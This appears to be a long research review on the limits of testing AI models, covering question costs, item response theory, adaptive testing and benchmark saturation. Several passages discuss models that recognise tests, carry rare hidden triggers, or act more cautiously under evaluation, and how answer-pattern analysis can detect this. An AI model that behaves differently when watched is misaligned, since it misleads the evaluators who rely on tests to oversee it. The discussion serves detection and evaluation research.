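# Whether AI testing is limited by the examiner's questions or by the model's opacity

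## The two limits and how to compare them

Examining an AI model means giving it questions or tasks and inferring from the answers what it can do. AI companies test their own models before release, and outside evaluators and academics test them too. The examiner (a person, a team or a program) wants to learn about the model's competence, meaning what it can do reliably across a whole domain, including the cases nobody asked about. Two limits make this difficult. The examiner can ask only so many good questions, and the model is opaque, meaning that the examiner can see what it knows or computes only through its outputs. A shortage of questions calls for better test design and more hours from experts, while opacity calls for spending on access to the model's internals and on tools for reading them.

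Suppose a physician has one hour to find out whether a model understands cardiology. The model answers each question with a page of text within seconds, but she can't get through a hundred questions in that hour because she needs time to think of ones worth asking and to judge the replies.

### Three budgets

The examiner's question budget is the number of useful questions she can devise, ask and check with the time, money and knowledge she has. Each step draws on different resources, so the budget is set by the step she can do the fewest times. If she can devise six questions in an hour, run 500 and check the answers to twelve, her budget is six.

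Testing a model on short questions costs almost nothing, and much of what testers do spend is unnecessary. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes how researchers cut the computation for one large benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Costs rise when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. One leaderboard's 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, and repeating them eight times to measure consistency would cost roughly $320,000. Trimming agent benchmarks saves much less, a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best. Limited access can also restrict the number of runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single rate-limited connection to a new model, and that some now get days with it instead of weeks.

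None of that troubles the physician. Devising questions does. Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, logged the hours behind 100 questions for an entrance examination in emergency medicine in Hong Kong. The work took 96 person-hours, or 58 minutes per question, so at that rate her hour buys one. Only 51% of the finished questions were good at telling strong candidates from weak ones. (The usual measure is the share of correct answers among the top 27% of candidates minus the share among the bottom 27%, and a difference of 0.30 counts as good.)

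Other estimates are lower. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* puts an educator's time at 30 to 60 minutes per question, and *Large language models for generating medical examinations* cites a study in which people working from two textbooks wrote 50 questions in 211 minutes, about four minutes each. The Hong Kong questions probably took longer because a review panel had to approve them, while the textbook questions tested plain knowledge. So the physician might write anywhere from one question to fourteen. She needs discriminating questions, whose answers are likely to differ between a model that has the competence and one that lacks it. Law and colleagues measured discrimination on 24 junior doctors, and a question that distinguishes among junior doctors may not do so among models.

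In some fields, just the material for a test is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to make a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark, his team would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Somebody then has to check the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the writers do most of this in advance, when they set the answer key. Open answers need a reader who knows the subject and has time. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is a well-staffed version of the physician's task. Sixteen cardiologists built 2,263 test items from hospital records and examination data, two senior colleagues reviewed the items, and seven models produced 15,841 answers. On emergency management, the answers averaged 86.80 out of 100 for overall clinical quality but contained only 34.75% of the points that the cardiologists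 had listed as required. Matching answers against a list can miss a point that a model phrased differently, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a physician skimming for general soundness would form an impression close to the overall quality score, and the missing points may be the ones that matter, such as a contraindication or when to call for help.

Even the answer key can be wrong. On the benchmark's five-option ethics questions, the models averaged 17.34%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues could not tell from the total scores whether the scenarios were hard, the options were ambiguous or the answer key was wrong.

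Devising test questions can take far less human time than checking the results, as a study in mathematics shows. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write questions and answer one another's, which produced 2,464 question-answer pairs. Devising the questions took almost no human time, and model usage for the whole project cost about $3,300. People with graduate degrees then spent about 90 hours settling disputed claims of error, and Marro and colleagues called this labour "the primary constraint".

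### Two kinds of opacity

Opacity also needs dividing. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects some of the ways philosophers of science do this. Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Burrell sorts opacity by its source: the system's scale and complexity, the observer's lack of technical training, or secrecy by a company or state. For an examiner, the practical division is between internals she cannot read and answers that do not show what information the model has.

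An examiner may be unable to read a model's internals because the owner keeps them closed. She has only black-box access, which lets her send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the values the network computes as it works). A contract can grant white-box access, but access alone doesn't ensure that she will understand the model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even a network's designers, with full access to the learning process, may not understand how it learned.

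Answers can be uninformative for other reasons. In the emergency cases, a model that left out a contraindication may not have known about it, or may just not have mentioned it. Li and colleagues asked each question once, with no follow-up, so the scores do not show which. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly learn to do this, which leaves evaluators unsure how the same model would behave in ordinary use.

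A further question can sometimes clear up an uninformative answer. The physician can ask "When would you withhold this drug?" and quickly find out whether the omission was ignorance, without examining the model's internals. Some of the problems people attribute to opacity therefore come from asking too few questions. A model that behaves differently under test is harder to assess, because more questions of the same kind will mostly produce the same behaviour.

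### Which limit binds

Economists call a limit a binding constraint when relaxing it, with the others held fixed, would improve the result. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses this idea to help governments that cannot carry out every reform at once. It recommends ranking obstacles by how much removing each would help, and warns that the biggest obstacle may not be the binding one. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if the economy lacks demand for investment more than it lacks savings. Likewise, a model's internals can be completely opaque to an examiner without that opacity being what limits her assessment.

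To illustrate the same point with invented numbers, suppose the physician has ten good questions. One model answers openly and would get 80% of all cardiology questions right. Another is just as good, except that it gives dangerous advice when a rare combination of conditions comes up, as it does in one of every 10,000 questions she might draw. She can either get thirty more questions or borrow a tool that inspects a model's internals for such hidden faults and finds them four times out of five.

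| What she wants to know | Ten questions | Forty questions | Ten questions and the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open model's score: margin of error | about ±25 points | about ±12 points | about ±25 points |
| The faulty model: chance of catching the fault | 0.1% | 0.4% | 80% |

Questions are the binding constraint for the open model, and the tool adds nothing to her estimate because nothing is hidden. With the faulty model, she is limited by opacity instead, and the tool does improve her estimate. She could in principle find the fault by questioning alone, but she would need a very large number of questions. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), if a fault shows up with probability ε on each randomly drawn question, seeing it at least once with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε questions. A 95% chance of catching a one-in-10,000 fault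 therefore requires roughly 30,000 questions.

We can compare the two limits by holding one fixed, relaxing the other, and checking whether the assessment improves. It improves if the estimate of competence gets closer to the truth or the examiner catches more real faults. The result depends on which of these the examiner wants and on how far each limit is relaxed. A tool that could measure cardiological competence directly from the weights would also narrow the margin in the table's top row, so any fair comparison has to specify the tool.

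The two limits also interact, which makes them harder to compare. Hausmann and colleagues express the gain from easing one distortion in an economy as its direct effect plus its knock-on effects on all the other distortions. They rank reforms by their direct effects, mainly because nobody can estimate the knock-on effects with confidence. Testing probably has knock-on effects too, since an examiner who knows how developers trained a model, or what their own tests found, can choose better questions. If a study gives its examiners both inside information and more questions, nobody can tell which produced the improvement.

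Law and colleagues come close to isolating the limit set by the examiner's questions. Besides the 100 questions that people wrote, they had ChatGPT-4o draft another 100 and put both sets through the same review. Writing time fell from 71 hours to 2, while review time fell only from 17 hours to 15. The total dropped from 96 hours to 24.5, and review now made up most of it, so speeding up writing further would save almost no time. Quality slipped somewhat: 38% of the AI-drafted questions discriminated well, compared with 51% of the human-written ones, though the average discrimination of the two sets did not differ significantly. At those rates, and without anyone looking inside a model, an hour of a physician's time yields four questions instead of one, and one or two good questions instead of about one every two hours.

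### Three positions

People who build tests tend to think good questions are scarce. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking", with the leading models crowding near the top of existing tests. Marro and colleagues expect a worse stage, in which people can no longer reliably write questions that separate the best models. The cost of devising questions supports the view that good ones are scarce, as does the price of raw material in a field like cybersecurity. But AI can draft questions cheaply, which counts against that view, at least in subjects where reviewers can keep up. Neither Karbasi nor Marro and colleagues argue that this shortage limits testing more than the model's opacity does.

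Another view is that outputs can never be enough, however many questions the examiner has. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that a model has too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter, and the results then depend on how they designed the inputs. But enough well-aimed questions would solve both problems, so these arguments support the rival view that the examiner's questions are the limit. Their other argument, that white-box access allows procedures no question can replace, is harder to answer with more questions. One such procedure is training the model a little further to see whether a dormant harmful ability becomes active.

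Srivastava states the position mathematically, but for a worst case in which a model's outputs match a safe model's exactly until some rare trigger appears. In his analysis, an examiner using white-box probing also has to rely on samples. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum that any informative audit needs. It also credits this access with advantages of its own, since an auditor can use the same method on a model of any design and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It leaves open the question of when an audit needs more than black-box access.

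The remaining position is that checking answers is the real limit. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *UQ*. They started with about three million unanswered questions that the public had posted on the Stack Exchange network, and filtered them down to 500 that were hard and well posed. Hard questions were plentiful, but the assessment still stalled because unsolved questions have no answer key. The models' answers to 144 of the questions passed an automatic screen, but human checkers could reach a verdict on only 91 of these, and most of the answers they judged were wrong.

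How widely this holds depends on the subject. A computer can run a program against test cases or verify a formal proof, and grading multiple-choice answers takes no expert once the answer key is correct, but checking a cardiac treatment plan requires a cardiologist. This position and the one about scarce questions lead to different spending decisions, since hiring more question writers would not have helped Nie and colleagues. The two still overlap, because a question is of little use to an examiner if nobody can check the answer.

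No school of thought defends the claim that questions limit assessment more than opacity does. The question of whether they do draws on several literatures. Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities, deals with getting the most out of a short test. AI evaluation provides most of the evidence on costs and failures. Studies of expertise help show what an examiner has to know. Complexity theory and scalable oversight, the search for ways in which weaker judges can supervise stronger systems, help show whether she can examine a model that knows more than she does. Researchers in these fields had aims other than comparing the two limits. For example, Law and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could write examination questions, and Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to get better access.

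## Choosing the most informative question from a stock

Psychometricians were shortening tests long before anyone tested a language model, because long tests tire people and cost money. They start from an easier position than the physician with one hour, because the questions and answer keys already exist and the examiner only has to choose which questions to ask. Psychometricians call such a stock of questions an item bank, and each question an item.

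Suppose a colleague lends the physician a bank of 2,000 cardiology questions. She would learn very little from most of them. Every model she might test can identify the chamber that pumps blood to the body, so a question about it can't separate a strong model from a weak one. Neither can a question that no model answers correctly.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. A widely used member of the family is the two-parameter logistic model:

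P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. If a is 1, a model with ability one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 27% of the time. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, so the question separates the two models much better.

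The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually set the average ability of the models they used to build it at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. A model with an ability of 1.5 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above that group's average, but this doesn't mean it is fit to advise a cardiac patient.

Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate them in a step called calibration. They give the questions to many models, record which answers were right, and look for the values of θ, a and b that best fit the results. They can then estimate a new model's ability from any handful of the calibrated questions, and compare models that answered different questions on one scale. Percentage scores don't allow this comparison, because 80% on easy questions doesn't show the same ability as 80% on hard ones.

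The method can also separate models with identical scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that each got 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6, because the higher-rated model did better on the harder questions, which were also better at telling stronger models from weaker ones.

### How much one answer is worth

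An answer is most useful when the examiner could not have predicted it. Fisher information puts a number on this. For the two-parameter model, the information from one question is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, when the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and falls towards zero as that chance approaches 0% or 100%. Information also depends on the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination makes a well-matched question four times as informative. If the answers are independent given ability, the questions' information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total.

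Say that every question in the bank has a discrimination of 1 and that the physician wants a standard error of 0.3. She needs a total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. The number of questions this takes depends on how well they match the model:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (well matched) | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
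| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 (far too easy) | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |

Questions that are too hard are as uninformative as questions that are too easy by the same margin. Higher discrimination helps only near the right difficulty. With a discrimination of a = 2, twelve well-matched questions would be enough, but the examiner would need more than 1,100 if they were all 3 units too easy.

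Matching question difficulty to the model's ability matters most when the test is short. Suppose the physician has time to check only twelve answers. If the questions are all 2 units too easy, her standard error is 0.89, which is hardly better than assuming the model is average, since models differ from one another by about 1 on this scale. Twelve well-matched questions reduce the error to 0.58, or to 0.29 if they also have a discrimination of 2.

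### One question at a time

To pick well-matched questions, the physician would have to know the model's ability, which is what she is trying to find out. An adaptive test gets around this by choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. ATLAS, the system that Li, Tang and colleagues built, works like this:

1. It starts with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale, and asks the question whose difficulty is closest to that.
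2. It marks the answer and updates the estimate, combining all the answers so far with a prior assumption about how ability varies among models.
3. It works out the standard error. If this has fallen below a chosen target and the model has answered at least 30 questions, the test ends. It also ends at 500 questions.
4. Otherwise it calculates how much information each remaining question would give at the current estimate, picks one at random from the best five, asks it, and returns to step 2.

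The random pick keeps the test from relying on the same few kinds of question. ATLAS also gives each question a third number, the chance that a weak model gets it right by guessing.

Suppose, for example, that abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that every question has a discrimination of 1. If the model gets the first question right, the estimate rises from 0 to about 0.4, and the next question has a difficulty near 0.4. If the model gets that second question wrong, the estimate drops back to just above 0. The early steps are large because there is little other evidence to outweigh a single answer, and they shrink as answers accumulate.

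When an examiner should stop asking questions depends on what they want to know. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, wanted to rank models, so their program stops once the order of each pair of adjacent models reaches a set level of confidence. It spends few questions on a model far ahead of the rest and many on models that are close together. If testing either model in a pair would settle their order, the program favours the cheaper one. They also extended the method to tasks such as summarisation and translation, where answers get graded scores because they are rarely just right or wrong.

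A practical drawback of adaptive tests is that each question has to wait for the previous answer. An examiner can send a model all the questions in a fixed test at once, but an adaptive test takes one round per question unless she chooses questions in batches. If an expert has to mark each answer before the program can continue, the expert has to be available throughout the test.

### How many questions the choice saves

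An adaptive test seems to need only a small fraction of the questions in the full bank. Li, Tang and colleagues tried the adaptive test ATLAS on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. They calibrated 5,600 questions on 3,467 models and tested 386 others. With the strictest stopping rule, ATLAS used 41 questions on average. Its ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 questions drawn at random.

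But an examiner who wants to save money would ask a random sample of the 5,600 questions rather than all of them, and choosing questions adaptively saves much less compared with a random sample. Li, Tang and colleagues also converted their estimates into percentage scores. On HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods), about 30 adaptively chosen questions predicted the full score about as well as 100 random ones, to within 0.3 percentage points. Adaptive selection therefore needed about a third as many questions as random sampling, which is still a worthwhile saving but far less than the hundredfold reduction that the size of the bank suggests.

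The HellaSwag estimates were also less precise than the stopping rule implied. ATLAS normally stopped at a standard error of 0.1, which should give an average error of about 0.08, but the actual average was about twice that. The average error on TruthfulQA was 0.064, so the problem does not affect every benchmark. Still, an examiner should check the reported precision against a longer test before relying on it.

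Some of the benefit of item response theory comes from scoring the answers better, whichever questions the examiner asks. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, measured the two effects separately. They followed six models through training, testing each at between 61 and 94 stages on six benchmarks, with question values calibrated on 102 other models. To judge a test, they asked how well its result predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. The table gives the average error in places, so lower is better:

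| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage score | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, ability score | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, ability score | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With ten questions, better scoring accounted for 5.9 of the 9.9 places gained, and adaptive choice for the other 4. With 500 questions, adaptive choice added almost nothing. It did more to steady scores between training stages. At 100 questions, ability scoring alone reduced the measure of fluctuation from 19.8 to 17.8, while adaptive questions reduced it to 6.1. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, the adaptive method beat random sampling on both measures with fifty times fewer questions.

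It also avoided mislabeled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 with a wrong answer key, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. A question with a wrong key tends to have low discrimination, because strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so the program rarely selects it. This gives some protection to an examiner who can't recheck every answer key, provided enough models have already answered the questions.

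### More than one ability

All of this assumes that a single number can describe what the bank measures. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and 192 models. They counted the response that each benchmark rewards, usually the safe one, as correct. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though these names are their interpretation of which benchmarks go together.

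Scores on some of the benchmarks are negatively correlated. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average of the two scores would hide both results, even if it were estimated more precisely.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore built a separate 25-question test for each factor. All three tests were more accurate than random sets of the same size, but only barely for contextual harm (an error of 0.065 against 0.067). When individual benchmarks were tested adaptively, ten questions gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones on three benchmarks. The advantage fell to 4–21% at 25 questions, and by 50 questions random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

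She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, found that the number of abilities a test assumes also matters in everyday use. They studied a data-analysis agent at Meta that developers test constantly, on 519 questions that take about three hours to run. They calibrated their methods on 287 earlier runs and checked them on 287 later ones. With 100 questions, random sampling missed the full score by 2.94 points, and an adaptive test that assumed one ability did barely better, missing it by 2.92. An adaptive test that allowed for several abilities cut the error to 1.97 points.

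The team deployed a fixed set of questions instead. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. With 100 questions, the set's error was 2.65 points. It was simpler to run and also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration.

### Answers that do not fit together

A calibrated question bank can also make a model slightly less opaque. If a model fails easy questions but passes much harder ones, that pattern is improbable at any level of ability, even when the total score looks normal. Psychometricians spot cheating and careless answers by calculating how likely a test taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability, and flagging patterns that are too unlikely.

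Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this method on models that behave differently when tested. They told models that an evaluation was under way and to be as cautious as possible. Some models got this instruction for every question, some only for the category of harm they were weakest in, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a cutoff that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the method detected 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase.

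It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that is naturally cautious. Comparing a new 40-question result with an earlier estimate of the model's ability caught 84% of them. An examiner can therefore detect some hidden changes in behaviour without access to the model's internals, as long as the change is uneven or she has tested the model before. These models were only following an instruction, though, and one that had learned to fake a consistent pattern would probably be harder to catch.

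### Whether random questions would do as well

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, argue that careful selection helps much less than its supporters think. They compared eleven ways of predicting a full benchmark score from 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. Averaging the results on 50 random questions missed the true score by 4.8 points. They then predicted the full score from the random questions using a regression, a formula fitted to other models' results. This reduced the error to 2.9 points, a smaller error than almost every method that selects its questions carefully achieved. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best one reduced the error only to 2.7 points.

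None of the eleven methods was adaptive, so the comparison does not show that adaptive tests fail. It is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that, at small sample sizes, over half the gain in predicting ranks came from how they scored the answers. Both results suggest that an examiner with access to other models' scores should improve her scoring first, since that requires no extra questions and no waiting between questions.

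Later work explains why random sampling is hard to beat and when it goes wrong. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of choosing questions on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores estimated from a random 10% of the questions differed from the full-benchmark scores by 3.17 points on average. The average difference was 3.26 points for a well-known method that uses item response theory to choose a fixed set of questions, and 6.78 points for one that groups similar questions and takes a representative of each group.

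Most random samples of questions are good, but a few are very bad. Language models share designs and training data, so they tend to fail on the same questions. If a sample happens to be easy, all their scores will be too high, and testing more models on it won't average the error away. This matters less to an examiner who only wants to rank the models, since a shift shared by all of them leaves their order unchanged, but it could badly mislead one who has to decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold.

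Ling, Zhong and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the examiner has a few inexpensive models answer a larger pool of questions, draws many random samples from the pool, and keeps the sample on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. On the text benchmarks, this reduced the average error at 10% from 3.17 to 2.67 points and made very bad samples rarer.

In these results, adaptive choice helps mostly in tests of fewer than about 50 questions. It should therefore help the physician, who can check twelve answers in an hour. A laboratory that runs thousands of automatically marked questions would gain little unless each question is an expensive task for an agent.

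### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

The methods that predict scores from other models' results have a more serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison using the weaker half of the models for calibration and the strongest 30% for testing. This is closer to real use, because the model an examiner most wants to understand is often the best one yet. Plain random sampling was unaffected, with an error of 4.6 points. The regression that had done so well earlier now had an error of 13.6 points, about three times as large. It had been fitted to the relationship between 50 answers and the full score among weak models, and that relationship did not hold for strong ones.

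Methods that used item response theory held up much better, but with errors of 4.7 and 5.1 points they no longer beat random sampling. Only one method still did so on average, with an error of 4.0 points. It predicts the model's result on every question from other models' results, then uses the 50 real answers to correct for errors in those predictions. If the predictions are useless, its estimate is roughly the plain average, so it does little worse than random sampling. Asking 100 random questions instead of 50 reduced the error to 3.1 points without any prediction.

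Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with adaptive tests. Questions that none of the calibration models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data show only that they are very hard. A new model that is stronger than the rest soon reaches these questions, and the program then has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models. But when the first model solves such questions, there are not yet other models of similar strength, and it takes answers from several to tell which questions are harder.

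Li, Tang and colleagues measured how well calibration stays accurate for newer models. They calibrated questions from ARC, a science test, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used them to test 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, which is tolerable for many purposes. But the later models were not selected for being stronger, so this was a less demanding check than the one Zhang and colleagues ran.

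### Why a hundred questions may count for fewer

The formula for the standard error assumes that, for a model of a given ability, the answer to one question does not help predict the answer to another. Real questions violate this assumption. If the physician asks ten questions about atrial fibrillation, a model that is good on that topic will do better on all ten than its general ability in cardiology would suggest. She therefore learns a lot about the model's ability on atrial fibrillation, but much less about its ability in cardiology than the formula implies.

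If ρ is the average correlation that remains between questions after allowing for ability, then n equally informative questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, for instance, 40 questions are worth about 14, and no number of further questions of the same kind could take the total past 20.

An informal analysis on a web forum estimated the effect for Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, using about 1,000 questions and 70 models. Its best estimate of the correlation was 0.0008, which puts the ceiling at about 1,260 independent questions. On that estimate, the existing 1,000 are equivalent to about 560 independent questions, and writing another 1,000 would add the equivalent of only about 215 more.

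These figures are rough. Other estimates from the same data put the ceiling at 518 and 746, and the formula treats all questions as equally informative, although some are more informative than others. The analysis also estimated the correlation from only 200 questions, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate. An estimate that uncertain is of little use to anyone who is paying experts to write biology or cybersecurity questions and wants to know how fast the returns fall before buying another thousand.

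Very small correlations can matter even in a short test. Across the five benchmarks that Li, Tang and colleagues used, the average correlation ranged from 0.002 to 0.011, which they reasonably describe as close to zero. But taken at face value, a correlation of 0.011 would make 40 questions only as informative as about 28 uncorrelated ones. An adaptive program that selects questions only for their information may make this worse by picking several on one topic. Li, Tang and colleagues recommend adding a rule that the test must cover the whole subject, and the physician could apply the same rule by hand.

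### What the bank costs

An examiner needs calibrated questions before running the first adaptive test. The HellaSwag calibration used 3,467 models' answers to 5,600 questions, more than 19 million answers in all, which Li, Tang and colleagues got free from a public leaderboard. If the question bank is new, or is private and has no published results, the examiner has to collect the answers herself. Balkır and colleagues report that their adaptive tests used only 2% of the questions, but that the savings made up for the work of calibration only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

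Calibrating on too few models gives unreliable values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 questions that seemed to discriminate best in one half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Many had looked good by luck, and a program that always picks the questions with the highest values will keep choosing them. A statistical correction that pulls extreme values towards the average raised the figure to 68%.

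A cardiology bank would be much harder to calibrate than HellaSwag. The benchmark that sixteen cardiologists built had answers from seven models, far too few for calibration. If the physician calibrated her 2,000 questions on 100 models, she would have 200,000 answers to mark, which would take nearly 17,000 hours at twelve open answers an hour. Multiple-choice questions would solve the marking problem, but they would not show whether a model mentions a contraindication unprompted.

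*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. Some of the papers covered methods that skip whole benchmarks and predict the missing scores. Separating two nearly equal models may take almost the full set of questions.

Adaptive selection reduces the number of questions a model has to answer from an existing bank, but not the work of devising them. The reduction matters when each question is a long task for an agent or when an expert has to mark the answer. At the Hong Kong examination's rate of 58 minutes per question, devising a bank of 2,000 would take more than 1,900 hours, whether a model then answered all of the questions or only 40.

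An adaptive test needs a larger stock of questions than a fixed test of the same length. A fixed test of 40 questions needs only those 40, while an adaptive one needs enough questions at every level of difficulty to suit any model, and most of them will go unused for any one model. Building such a stock makes sense for an organisation that tests hundreds of models on the same subject, as the large leaderboards do, but little sense for a physician who wants to examine one model once.

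The bank also limits what any selection method can achieve. If the hardest question is 3 units below a model's ability, the physician needs 246 questions for a standard error of 0.3. At 5 units below, she needs nearly 1,700. She could reduce the number to 45 only with harder questions, which someone, or perhaps a program that drafts questions to a chosen difficulty, would first have to write.

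## Writing questions hard enough to separate models

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Replacing it takes harder questions, and even the specialists who can write them make a surprising number of mistakes.

### What goes into one question

Suppose the physician wants a cardiology question that the best models get wrong. She may need someone more specialised than she is to write it, since the models have learned the textbook material. The research organisation Epoch AI recruits professional mathematicians for its mathematics tests, and for one test it asks them for problems they know from their own research.

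Then the author has to write the question. In the Hong Kong study, writing took about 43 minutes per question and review took another 10, but those questions only had to challenge junior doctors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take several days. The author has to solve each problem to produce an answer key, and a reviewer has to solve it again to check the key independently. At five hours per solution, solving all 338 problems in the benchmark twice would take 3,380 hours, not counting the time to invent them.

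The answer must also take a form that somebody can mark. Models taking FrontierMath submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and a computer checks it. Marking therefore takes almost no effort, but the question writer can't ask for a proof or an explanation.

Reviewers look for unclear wording and wrong answers, but they miss a lot. In January 2026 METR overhauled the software tasks it had been using for ten months. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of another 40, which together made up nearly a third of the set. In most cases the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or a model could earn the points without doing the work.

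Finally, the examiner tries the question on current models. A model can fail because the question is hard or because it is broken, and a control helps distinguish the two. When Epoch AI tested models on a set of unsolved problems, it also gave them easier versions with known solutions. The models could generally solve these, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. The trial also tested the programs that check the answers.

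### FrontierMath reaches 94%

Expert-written tests have been going out of date quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $100,000 to make and was very difficult for models in early 2024, but they had saturated it about a year later. Experts then wrote Humanity's Last Exam explicitly to stay ahead of them. Nie and colleagues point out that its top score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. The higher score came from OpenAI's Deep Research, which can search the web, so part of the rise probably reflects better tools.

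FrontierMath was a more ambitious attempt. Its base set, Tiers 1 to 3, now has 295 problems, and Tier 4 adds 43 exceptionally difficult ones. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve problems private so that models can't learn the answers in training. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so some caution is warranted about the scores of OpenAI's models.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and dropping 12. Tier 4 lost 7 of its 50 problems and the easier tiers lost 5 of their 300, but errors were slightly less common in Tier 4 (38% of problems, compared with 43%). Some corrections may only have clarified the wording, so the share of wrong answer keys was probably below 42%. Still, expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so an examiner with less money should expect an error rate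 at least as high.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reported that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year, even though he was more bullish about AI than most forecasters. If even optimists underestimate progress by that much, question writers will struggle to judge how hard a question must be to still be useful when it is ready.

A model can score 94% only if nearly all the answer keys are right, unless it reproduces their mistakes. The revision therefore showed how good the models were, and that the test was almost too easy for them. On the base set's 295 problems, a score of 94% means about 18 failures, and the margin of sampling error is about ±2.7 points. A model that scored 96% would have solved only six more problems. If six of the keys were still wrong, they would account for a third of the failures.

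### When the model is right and the key is wrong

A faulty answer key can make a model's correct answers look wrong, as happened in a test of theoretical physics. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of those answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

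If there had been four such answers, the first marking would have given 90% instead of 98%. An examiner who trusted the answer key would have concluded that the model failed one calculation in ten and might have looked for a weakness that wasn't there.

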